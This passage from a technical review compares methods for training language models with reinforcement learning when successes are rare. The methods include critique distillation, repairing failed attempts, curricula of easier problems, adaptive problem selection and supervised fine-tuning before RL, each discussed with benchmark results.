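NAPO raised pass@256 from 70% to 80% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 46.7% to 53.3% on the 2025 ones, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model and groups of eight. Each set has only 30 problems, so the gains were three problems in 2024 and two in 2025. Pass@1 rose slightly on the first set and fell slightly on the second. On Math-Beyond, a collection meant to test whether training extends a model's range, the untrained model had the highest pass@256 at 39.8%, compared with 35.9% for NAPO and 33.7%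 for GRPO.

A control run gave every failure in an all-fail group the same advantage of −0.1. It scored 20 points below NAPO in pass@1 on the 2024 problems, which implies roughly 10%. GRPO, which ignores those groups, reached 28%, and the untrained model 9%. The uniform penalty thus removed most of the benefit of training. It is still unclear why graded penalties avoid this. RL-ZVP penalizes uncertain tokens less, while NAPO penalizes early uncertainty. Both reportedly improve on GRPO, so the success of either is weak evidence for its account of entropy. Zhu and colleagues warn that early uncertainty may not identify useful failures when the model rarely comes close to a solution.

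### Critiques in words

A critique can provide much more information than a penalty, because it can say where the mistake is. Song and colleagues developed two methods that use critiques during training but aim for a model that does well without them. Their *self-distillation* method works as follows:

1. The policy writes a first attempt y₀ to the prompt x.
2. A judge, which is another language model, writes a critique of it.
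3. The policy sees the prompt, its first attempt and the critique, and writes a second attempt y₁.
4. The checker scores y₁, and the update changes the probability of y₁ given the original prompt alone.

The last step turns a skill at revising into a skill at solving. Its update is

(r(x, y₁) − b) ∇log π(y₁ | x),

where the baseline b is the average reward of the *first* attempts. If all eight first attempts fail, b is 0, and every correct second attempt has an advantage of 1. The more usual baseline, the average reward of the second attempts, would defeat the purpose. If the critiques were so good that all eight second attempts succeeded, every advantage would be zero again.

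The second attempts come from a policy that has seen a critique, so they are off-policy for the original prompt. An exact correction would multiply each update by the importance weight π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x, y₀, critique). Song and colleagues omit this weight because it varies wildly over long responses and made training unstable. Omitting it also matters for sparse rewards, because a corrected solution then counts fully however unlikely the model was to write it unaided, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The weighted update would on average equal the ordinary policy gradient, which is tiny when p is tiny.

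Their second method, *feedback modelling*, adds a loss that trains the policy to predict the judge's critique of its attempt. This gives a gradient on every token of the critique even if no attempt succeeds. The model may learn to represent the features of a problem that distinguish good attempts from bad ones, although this loss doesn't train it on corrected solutions.

The policy in their experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. All scores below are for a single attempt without a critique:

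| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over two attempts, with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

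(For the last two rows, the models trained on DAPO's maths problems.)

On two of the three puzzles, showing the policy critiques during training was not enough to improve its first attempts, but the two new methods made a large difference. The exception was Binary Matrix, where ordinary GRPO over two attempts did nearly as well. On competition maths, the gains over GRPO were only two to four points. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with only a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, self-distillation did clearly worse on both tasks they tested. Much of its benefit therefore comes from the content of the critique.

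That content comes from a model about thirty times the size of the policy. In one example, the policy had come to declare every problem infeasible, and a critique corrected this, which a string of zero rewards could not do. But a judge that can find the mistake can often solve the problem too, and its critique may reveal much of the solution. The main results do not include a run that trains directly on the judge's solutions, so they cannot show whether the policy learns more from critiques than it would from the same model's demonstrations.

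### Repairing a failed attempt

A stronger model can rewrite part of a failed attempt instead of commenting on it. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this for agents, which take many actions in sequence, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. One of their models averaged 84 turns per attempt. For each all-fail group, their method, SPLICE, picks one attempt at random. A 122-billion-parameter model reads it along with the checker's output, chooses a point to return to, and writes three alternative passages from there. The policy then completes the attempt three times from the end of each passage.

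The share of successes estimates the passage's value for this policy. This is the same V as in VinePPO, but now it can be above zero because the missing step came from outside the policy. In one example, a bug fix in a software library, the three passages led to zero, one and three successes. SPLICE discarded the first and trained the policy on the other two by supervised fine-tuning, with weights of about 0.12 and 0.88. The loss covers only the inserted passages.

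On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.2% of tasks before training, 15.9% after GRPO and 25.7% after SPLICE. A stronger 9-billion-parameter model solved 53.2%, 58.4% and 61.2%, respectively. Of the training tasks it had initially failed, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 8.1% after GRPO and 18.9% after SPLICE. Training on a single passage without first testing what the policy could do with it gave only 21.2% on the benchmark, so the testing helped. Letting the large model finish the attempts gave about the same score as SPLICE, 26.2%, but took four times as many turns from that model.

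If no stronger model is available, the known answer can guide changes to a failed attempt. The checker uses this answer only to return a 0 or a 1. *LatentRevise*, by Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), uses it to work out how the attempt should change. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, before processing it. Embeddings can change gradually, so one can compute which small changes to them would make the right answer more likely.

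The method takes the first 80% of a failed response as the part to revise. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the embeddings E of that part to lower the loss

L = log P(old ending | E) − log P(known answer | E) − 0.1 · log P(original text | E).

The first term makes the failed ending less likely. The second makes the known answer more likely right after a phrase such as "the final answer is", and the third keeps the revised part close to ordinary language. Without further limits, the adjustment could encode the answer in embeddings that correspond to no text. To prevent this, each of the ten steps moves every embedding slightly towards that of the real token that lowers the loss fastest.

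The model then writes a new ending from the revised embeddings. If that ending reaches the right answer, the software converts each embedding back to the nearest token and adds the result to the group of failed attempts, giving it one success. With the published step sizes, the original token keeps about two-thirds of the weight in each embedding, so the conversion probably restores much of the original text. The typical training example would then be a flawed start followed by a correction, and many of the new endings do contain phrases like "wait, let me reconsider".

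Guo and colleagues tested this on problems that the base model had failed 32 times in a row, which made up 46.6% of the training set for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 25.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, the method produced at least one correct solution to about 40% of them. The scores below are averages over four maths benchmarks after training only on these problems:

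| Training | 1.5 billion, pass@1 | 1.5 billion, pass@32 | 8 billion, pass@1 | 8 billion, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

LatentRevise's gains over groups of 16 are modest at pass@1, but it was also faster, taking 7.2 hours with the smaller model, compared with 9.6 for groups of 16. Since doubling the group size helped so much, some of these problems must have had success rates high enough for ordinary sampling to find a correct answer.

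The failed attempt provides a text to revise, but the direction of the revision comes mostly from the known answer. Removing one term of the loss at a time shows this. Without the known answer, the smaller model's pass@1 fell from 18.1% to 11.0%, well below the untrained model. Without the term that pushes the model away from the failed ending, pass@1 fell only to 17.3%.

Knowing the answer is not enough, however. Guo and colleagues also tried a method in which a copy of the model sees the answer and supplies target probabilities for each token of the policy's own attempts. This reduced the smaller model's pass@1 to 7.1%. They attribute the drop to the fact that the copy already knows the answer, which they say makes it a poor guide to finding it. The original version of the method shows the copy a full worked solution, so this test may understate how well the method works. LatentRevise has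 a related weakness. It checks only the final answer, so a response that the revised embeddings have steered to the right number passes even if its reasoning is still wrong.

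## Adding easier problems

A developer can also add easier problems to the training set without changing the reward or the algorithm. If the model sometimes solves these problems, GRPO has successes to reinforce. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns may also raise its success rate p on a harder problem. Once p is high enough for the model to solve the harder problem occasionally, that problem also provides a training signal. The easier problems need checkable answers but not worked solutions.

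Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps of the same kind, and the model gets each step right half the time. It then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and a group of eight rollouts almost never contains a success. The model solves a five-step version 3% of the time, so about 22% of groups contain a success. If training on the short version raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the success rate on the ten-step problem rises to 60%, although the model has never trained on it. This works only if the hard problem consists of the same kind of steps as the short one.

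### Which easy star graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh mixed easier graphs, in equal proportion, with the star graphs that have ten branches of length ten. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had never solved the harder graphs, and step-level rewards had not helped. They trained on the mixture with plain Dr. GRPO.

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Result on the hard graphs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
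| Five branches of length five | About 85% solved | Learned a search that carried over |
| Two branches of length five | No improvement | Often explored two branches, then answered |
| Five branches of length two | No improvement | Looked the answer up in the list of edges |
| All three kinds | Learned to solve them | Training reward reached 1.0 |

In the two failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, which is what a model earns by solving every easy graph and no hard one. In both cases, the model had learned a method that worked only on the easy graphs. In one mixture, the easy graphs had two branches, so checking both always found the target. In the other, the easy graphs had very short branches, so the model never had to follow a path to its end and go back, and its responses to the hard graphs showed no sign of backtracking.

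With the two-branch habit alone, the model would still find the target a fifth of the time, so it presumably also made mistakes on the longer branches, as the base model seems to have done.

A model trained only on the graphs with five branches of length five solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Most of the improvement therefore came from transfer, and including hard graphs in the mixture seems to have added the rest. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier graphs teach the model whole sequences of actions, such as following a branch to its end without inventing nodes and then returning to the centre. Later attempts can combine these sequences instead of searching token by token.

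It is hard to tell in advance which easy problems will teach the right method, so they recommend including every available level of difficulty. This takes little effort when a program can generate the levels. But all their graphs are versions of one task, and a typical collection of maths problems is much more varied.

### When easy maths problems got in the way

Qu and colleagues found the opposite on competition maths. They added easy problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 30% of the time, to hard ones that it had failed 128 times in a row. They also tested the trained models on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and the generally harder HMMT 2025.

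| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |

Adding easy problems made the model much better at the benchmarks and much worse at the hard training problems. A developer who watched only the benchmark scores would have missed the decline. Increasing the number of easy problems from 256 to 1,000 did not reduce pass@16 on the hard set any further, so the model still solved about as many hard problems occasionally, but it no longer learned to solve them reliably.

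Some of this may be dilution. Hard problems made up half of the first mixture and a fifth of the second, so each one would get fewer rollouts in a run of equal length. But dilution should mainly slow learning down. With easy problems present, the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose faster at first, then levelled off below the share reached by training on hard problems alone. When the added problems were ones the model already solved 60% of the time, it ended up solving even fewer hard problems.

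### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to *ray interference*, an effect known from reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. Policy gradients favour tasks on which the policy already earns rewards, and because the tasks share weights, progress on those tasks can worsen performance on others.

The gradient formula from earlier shows how this can happen. Write it as ∇p = v · d, where v = p(1 − p) and d is the contrast between correct and wrong responses. Now train on one easy problem (E) and one hard problem (H) together, with a small step size η. To first order, the hard problem's success rate changes by

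Δp_H = η · v_H d_H · (v_H d_H + v_E d_E).

If d_E and d_H both have length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them, this becomes

Δp_H = η · v_H · (v_H + c · v_E).

In the brackets, v_H is the hard problem's own contribution and c · v_E is the easy problem's. At success rates of 0.57% and 30%, v_H is about 0.0057 and v_E is 0.21, which is 37 times as large. Even a slight conflict or agreement therefore has a large effect on p_H. For example, p_H falls whenever c is below −0.027, while at c = 0.1 the hard problem improves almost five times as fast as it would alone.

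When the two problems conflict, training goes through these stages:

1. The easy problem produces most of the groups that contain both successes and failures, so the weights move mainly in its direction.
2. This lowers p_H, which also shrinks v_H and weakens the hard problem's own contribution.
3. As the model masters the easy problem, v_E shrinks too. At a success rate of 99%, it is only 0.0099.
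4. Both contributions are now small, and the run stays on a plateau until rare successes on the hard problem build up its success rate again.

(The calculation leaves out clipping, the optimizer's rescaling and sampling noise, and the two directions need not have equal length.)

Qu and colleagues also ran an experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy problem. They chose two easy problems of similar difficulty for the base model. The text of one was closely related to that of the hard problem, and the text of the other was as unrelated as possible, judged by embedding similarity. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when it also trained on the unrelated problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone.

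They report the effect of the related problem inconsistently. In the main text, they write that it slightly sped up learning, but in the figure caption they write that learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. In both places, it did less harm than the unrelated problem. Since the two easy problems were about equally difficult, the difference must have come from their content, although with so few problems it could be specific to the ones they chose. The clear improvement came from adding a version of the hard problem that began with part of a solution.

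### Shared methods and starting success rates

The star-graph and maths results are compatible if the effect of adding easy problems depends on how much they have in common with the hard ones. Graphs with five branches of length five require the same search as the hard graphs, so c is probably well above zero. Easy competition problems may need entirely different mathematics from a given hard problem, so their average effect on it could be close to zero or negative.

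The starting success rate matters too. Dividing the last equation by p_H gives the hard problem's relative growth, which is about η · (v_H + c · v_E) when p_H is small. If p_H is one in a million, v_H is negligible and practically all growth has to come from other problems. This was roughly the case with the star graphs, where training on the hard graphs alone achieved nothing, so a mixture could hardly do worse. On the maths problems, ordinary training already worked, so adding easy problems had to produce better results than ordinary training to be useful.

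Neither experiment varies these two factors separately. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, come closer, because they compare two sets of easier problems, similar in difficulty, on a task where the model initially has almost no success. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes a text version of Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model must write a program in a language invented for the benchmark. In the target family, called HAS, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

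Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS test problems. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%. They are much stronger evidence of a low average than 128 failures on a single problem would be.

Sun and colleagues first trained the model on 350 basic problems, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. In one intermediate family, REGEX, the model must write programs that recognise colour patterns, as in HAS. In the other, COMPR, the programs must treat the colours as binary digits and check whether the number is large enough. After training on REGEX, the model mastered HAS almost completely, but after training on COMPR, its success rate on HAS stayed low. The two families are about equally hard for language models, so difficulty alone does not determine whether an easier problem helps.

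Other experiments suggest that models can at least combine skills they have learned separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that language models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Sun and colleagues similarly trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write simulations of bouncing objects. It learned about moving containers, gravity and other features in separate problems, and then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems that needed a qualitatively different approach, such as scenes with perfectly periodic motion.

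### Partial credit before full credit

A suitable set of easier problems is not always available, but in programming each test case can serve as a smaller goal. Sun and colleagues used test cases this way to train on HAS without any intermediate family. The model made no progress with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Partial credit can reward programs that don't look for the pattern. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

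After the switch from partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 further steps, then rose abruptly until the model solved nearly every problem. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give a success about every 13 steps. The warm-up therefore only had to make fully correct programs slightly less rare.

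Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise *grokking*, meaning abrupt improvement after a long apparent plateau, and describe it as the model discovering the key strategy. The shape of the curve is weak evidence of such a discovery. When the success rate p is small, each plain policy-gradient step raises it by an amount roughly proportional to p², so going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about ten times as long as going from 1% to 2%. The curve would therefore show a long plateau and a sudden rise even if the model were only strengthening a solution it had found early on. The change from 12,800 failures to near-perfect scores is better evidence that training extended the model's abilities.

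The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS. A short warm-up also made training on REGEX faster and steadier, although the model sometimes solved those problems from the start. On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit distinguished better failures from worse ones, but the scores rose a little and then stalled, and no program ever passed all the tests.

### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

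A developer with a large and varied collection of problems can have the training software choose among them. *Goldilocks RL*, the paper by Mahrooghi and colleagues that gives the √(p(1 − p)) bound, trains a second, smaller language model, the *selector*, to predict the standard deviation of the rewards that the policy's rollouts would earn on a problem. For each choice, the selector scores eight random candidates, and the software takes the one with the highest prediction 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. After the rollouts, the selector is trained on the measured standard deviation, so it can make predictions for problems that the policy has never attempted.

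Predicting the spread of rewards has an advantage over predicting the success rate. When a selector cannot distinguish problems the policy always solves from those it never solves, a prediction of the success rate will be about 0.5, which makes these problems look ideal. A prediction of the standard deviation will be 0, since rewards don't vary in either case, so the selector will skip them. This may be why a competing method that aims for a target success rate did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models tested.

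Those models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained on OpenMathReasoning, which has over three million problems. Goldilocks raised accuracy on held-out problems by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points over GRPO and reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps. Each method had eight graphics processors, and Goldilocks used one of its eight to run the selector. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, four runs averaged 44.5% accuracy with Goldilocks and 40.3% without. On Polaris, which has about 50,000 problems, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 points, and a method that tracks past results on each problem did better than Goldilocks for the largest model.

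These are good results for average accuracy, but we can learn little from them about problems with a near-zero success rate. The selector is designed to avoid those problems, so they enter training mainly through the random choices, at about a fifth of their usual share. Improvement on them then depends on transfer from problems of medium difficulty. Qu and colleagues found with their mixtures that training on such problems can improve benchmark scores while performance on the hardest problems falls behind.

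Cai and colleagues keep the hardest problems in. They sample up to 256 answers per problem and sort the problems into five bands by how many attempts the first success takes: one, 2 to 8, 9 to 32, 33 to 256, or more than 256. They then run supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten from each of the two hardest bands. Next, they run GRPO on a range of bands chosen to include many hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide a signal. They run the whole procedure three times, with new measurements each time.

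Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Summed over the models, the number of problems left unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Sampling the base models a second time would also have changed some results in both directions by chance, so the net fall of 188 is a safer figure than the 226.

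Even this figure does not isolate the effect of the choice of problems, because the curriculum also includes the teacher's solutions and ordinary reinforcement learning does not. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary training gave higher pass@256 than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks. Some base scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, built for long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of the 500 MATH problems on its first attempt. Cut-off responses or a wrong answer format may well account for many of its failures.

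### Problems that a model writes for itself

If no suitable easier problems exist, a language model can try to write them. The usual approach rewards or selects new problems by their difficulty. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) has the policy write variations on its training problems and rewards those it solves sometimes but not always. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) uses a teacher model to write harder versions of problems the student has mastered and new problems that target its mistakes on others. It leaves out problems that are still too difficult for the student. Neither method checks whether the new problems help with a particular unsolved one, and the REGEX and COMPR comparison showed that the right difficulty does not guarantee this.

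SOAR, the method proposed by Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measures this directly. It starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher copy writes problems and answers, the student copy trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement on real problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. For a batch of problems X, this reward is

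R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before,

with both accuracies measured on the hard problems.

According to Sundaram and colleagues, this made learning possible where the sparse reward alone had not. Rewards based on measured progress also avoided the instability and loss of variety they saw when rewards were based on proxies such as difficulty. Clear wording and sound structure in the teacher's problems mattered more to the student's progress than correct answers did. They conclude that a model can write useful stepping stones towards a hard problem without being able to solve it. This is plausible, since a model may be able to identify the parts of a topic but not combine them.

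The teacher's reward is also sparse. If the student still solves none of the hard problems after training on any batch, every batch gets a reward of 0. If the student solves one or two, this may be luck, so each batch has to be tested several times. *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for the teacher, reports how much training this took in its version of SOAR. Each update of the teacher used four batches of 64 problems. Each batch was used in four short training runs, in which a copy of the student trained for ten steps and was then tested on 92 hard problems. That makes 16 short runs per update, and 320 over the 20 updates of the single full run it reports. This version differed from the original SOAR in five ways, so the original may have needed a different amount of training.

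*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) proposes a test that needs no training runs but relies on other models as teachers. A teacher that has solved a problem breaks it down into easier, self-contained problems with solutions. A student model that had never solved the original is given these as worked examples and tries again. If none of the available students improves, the teacher writes a new set, with the failed one as an example of what to avoid. However, the test measures whether a student can use the solutions when they are provided, and a set that passes may still fail to improve the student once it has to work without them.

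## Supervised training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Training on easier problems can help a model solve a hard one, but the model still has to produce its first correct solution to the hard problem by itself. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person or another model can supply that solution, so training can begin even at a success rate of zero. Running SFT before reinforcement learning raised the final reward fivefold in some experiments and left the model worse than before in others. The result seems to depend largely on who wrote the demonstrations and how closely the model fits them.

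### The factor that imitation leaves out

Suppose a prompt x has a single correct response y*, and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The success rate is then π(y* | x) itself, and the two methods follow these gradients:

- SFT: ∇log π(y* | x)
- Expected reward: ∇π(y* | x) = π(y* | x) · ∇log π(y* | x) = 10⁻⁶ · ∇log π(y* | x)

Suppose that one response, y*, earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the policy samples y* with a probability of one in a million. The gradient of the expected reward then points in the same direction as the gradient from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on y*, but it is a million times smaller because it is multiplied by that probability. When a rollout produces y*, plain REINFORCE makes the same update as SFT would, but it takes a million rollouts on average to get one.

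A toy model shows the effect on training time. Let a single adjustable score z set the probability of success, π = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If π starts at 10⁻⁶, z starts at about −13.8. With a learning rate of 1, each SFT step raises z by 1 − π, which is close to 1 at first, so π reaches one half after about 15 steps. Each step along the exact reward gradient raises z by only π(1 − π), which starts at about 10⁻⁶, so reaching one half takes about a million steps. Razin and colleagues proved a gap of this kind for their simplified linear model.

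The SFT gradient shrinks only as the model learns to reproduce the demonstration. The gradient on each demonstrated token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.999 for one with probability 0.001. The largest gradients therefore fall on the tokens the model considered least likely. This is ideal if those tokens express the idea the model was missing, but the gradients are just as large if the tokens only reflect the notation of the demonstration's author or a habit of skipping steps.

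Real problems also have many correct responses, and a model can make one of them likely without learning to solve the problem. It can raise π(y* | x) almost to 1 by memorising y*, which may not help it with the next problem.

### From explained answers to cold starts

An early way to get demonstrations with little human effort was to have the model write them. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, the model attempts each question and the software keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. When the model fails, the software adds the right answer to the prompt and has the model generate reasoning that leads to it, a step called *rationalization*. SFT then trains the model on these explanations as if it had written them without seeing the answer, and the cycle repeats. A response that is very unlikely given the question alone can be likely once the answer is in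 the prompt, so rationalization yields training text for questions the model never solves. However, an explanation may reach the right answer only because the model could copy it from the prompt.

Razin and colleagues tested whether SFT could fix vanishing gradients. On NarrativeQA, where higher learning rates and entropy bonuses had failed, running SFT first raised the average training reward after reinforcement learning from 0.101 to 0.537, with similar rewards on test questions.

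They then reduced SFT to 1% of the demonstrations and 40% of the training steps, and later reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward that it reached after full SFT. Even this reduced SFT considerably lowered the number of prompts on which the reward hardly varied. So little data was probably enough because the small T5-base model had mainly failed to attempt the right task, and a few examples could correct that. The result is weaker evidence about problems where the model attempts the right task but cannot find a solution.

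The *cold-start data* of DeepSeek-R1 (2025) also served mainly to set the form of the reasoning. R1-Zero had learned without demonstrations, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the main R1 model with SFT on a few thousand long worked examples. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek as holding that this initial SFT is necessary. It cannot have been necessary for getting a reward, since R1-Zero already scored 15.6% on competition problems when its training began.

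Some tasks do seem to need a cold start. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model has to build a database of facts and then reason by looking things up in it. Reinforcement learning straight from the base model failed, even with a dedicated prompt and extra rewards for correct formatting. The model rarely produced a valid structure and relied on what it remembered instead. After SFT, reinforcement learning worked. Early SFT checkpoints scored lower than later ones at the start of reinforcement learning but about the same by the end, which again suggests that a small amount of SFT is enough to teach an unfamiliar format.

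### When the demonstrations contain the missing solution

Hard maths problems are a tougher test, because the model has to learn something about solving them from the demonstration. Qu and colleagues tried two ways of using reference solutions for SFT on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. In the first, they trained the model on the full human-written solutions. In the second, they kept only the opening of each solution, sampled continuations from the model until one reached the right answer, and trained on the opening plus that continuation.

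| Training on the hard problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| SFT on human opening and model's completion | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of SFT improved on the untrained model on the hard set, but by much less than reinforcement learning did. Training on the full human solutions also lowered the model's AIME score by 14 points, so it damaged abilities the model already had.

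Qu and colleagues do not make clear whether the SFT rows include any reinforcement learning afterwards. They introduce both methods as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but they also describe adding reinforcement learning as a further experiment, which made almost no more problems solvable than ordinary training did. Either way, SFT did not help. But ordinary reinforcement learning already made progress on this set of problems, so the comparison does not show what SFT would do on problems where reinforcement learning earns no reward.

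One likely cause is that people leave out most of the reasoning a model needs. A textbook solution to the remainder problem might read: "By Fermat's little theorem 7¹² leaves remainder 1, so 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴, which is 9." A reasoning model would usually work out 7² and 7⁴ step by step, perhaps try a wrong exponent first, and check the result. SFT on the textbook version trains it to write the 9 at once. On a new problem it will then skip the working just as confidently, which makes it more likely to be wrong. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that training on terse human solutions can lead to superficial imitation.

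Memorisation is another possible cause. Qu and colleagues argue that several passes of SFT on human solutions make the model memorise them, leaving a low-entropy policy that explores little. Stopping SFT early also fails, they argue, because it leaves a high-entropy policy that cannot reliably write in either its old style or the new one.

Memorisation may not explain this result, though. The published settings are three passes over the data in batches of 128. If the data held one solution for each of the 256 hard problems used in the paper's mixtures, the model received only about six updates, which seems too few to memorise much. In that case, the change of style probably caused most of the harm.

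### Training on the model's own rare successes

Setlur and colleagues avoided the problem of style by using demonstrations in the model's own words. For each of the 1,000 hard problems, they used the correct solution they had sampled from the base model, with all of its reasoning. They ran SFT on these solutions with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and then ran reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning did better than reinforcement learning alone, and was the strongest of the methods that the paper compared with its own. However, entropy dropped sharply after SFT and kept falling during reinforcement learning, to values as low as 0.01. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 steps. Reinforcement learning seemed mostly to make the model more likely to produce solutions that it could already produce after SFT.

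If every token were a choice between two options, a model with an entropy of 0.01 would take the less likely option about once in 770 tokens, and a model with an entropy of 0.2 would take it about once in 20. If the right solution to an unsolved problem needs several unusual choices, the lower-entropy model will almost never make all of them in one rollout.

It may seem odd that a model's own writing can change it so much. The reason lies in the difference between learning to succeed and learning to repeat one success. Suppose SFT had unlimited correct samples for a problem. Its target would be the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses, and the distance to that target is

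KL(π(· | x, correct) ‖ π(· | x)) = log(1/p),

which is only 6.9 at a success rate of one in a thousand. (Setlur and colleagues use the same fact in their theory, where the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.) With a single demonstration y*, the target is that one text, and the distance becomes log(1/π(y* | x)). For a solution of 5,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3 per token, this is 1,500. Fitting the text completely therefore asks for a change about 200 times as large as the change needed to succeed every time, and nearly all of it concerns wording.

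More demonstrations per problem would bring the target closer to the harmless one. Setlur and colleagues agree that a much larger set would ease the collapse, but each further success takes another 1/p attempts on average. Stopping SFT early takes less compute, though they warn that it can leave the model underfitted and exploring at random.

### People, stronger models or the model itself

Demonstrations can come from people, from the model itself, or from a stronger model, and each source has a different limitation. Human solutions exist for most competition problems, but they are short and unlike a model's reasoning. The model's own successful attempts match its way of reasoning, but finding them takes the same sampling that made reinforcement learning slow, which is impractical when only one attempt in a million succeeds. A stronger model can write long, explicit solutions to problems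 that the model being trained has never solved, but only if there is a stronger model that can solve them.

The best results come from stronger models. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, used about 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, all checked for a correct answer. They trained two models with SFT and then ran 500 steps of GRPO on the same problems:

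| Model | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 43.7% |

(The two rows average over different sets of maths benchmarks.)

Llama is the clearest example of SFT overcoming sparse rewards. Its original training included little mathematical reasoning, and methods that mixed demonstrations into reinforcement learning from the start began with a reward near zero and improved slowly. After SFT, about 60% of rollouts earned a reward in the first reinforcement learning steps. The model may have memorized some of these solutions, because both stages used the same problems. But before any reinforcement learning, it also scored 33.9% on benchmarks outside the training set, so it must have learned more than the individual solutions.

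Differences in the data and the starting models may explain why SFT worked so well here and so badly for Qu and colleagues. The 46,000 long reasoning traces used here teach a general way of working, while Qu and colleagues' small set of terse solutions mostly teaches those solutions. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had also already been trained extensively and scored 48% on AIME, so SFT could easily disturb skills that Llama did not yet have. None of these experiments compares all three sources of demonstrations with the same model and the same problems, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

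Another Llama experiment supports the importance of written-out reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with few problems, with partly wrong rewards, and with the model's own majority answer in place of a known one. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned substantially only after SFT on explicit reasoning traces; SFT on solutions without that reasoning was not enough. These tests used few problems or unreliable rewards rather than sparse rewards, so the result applies only partly here.

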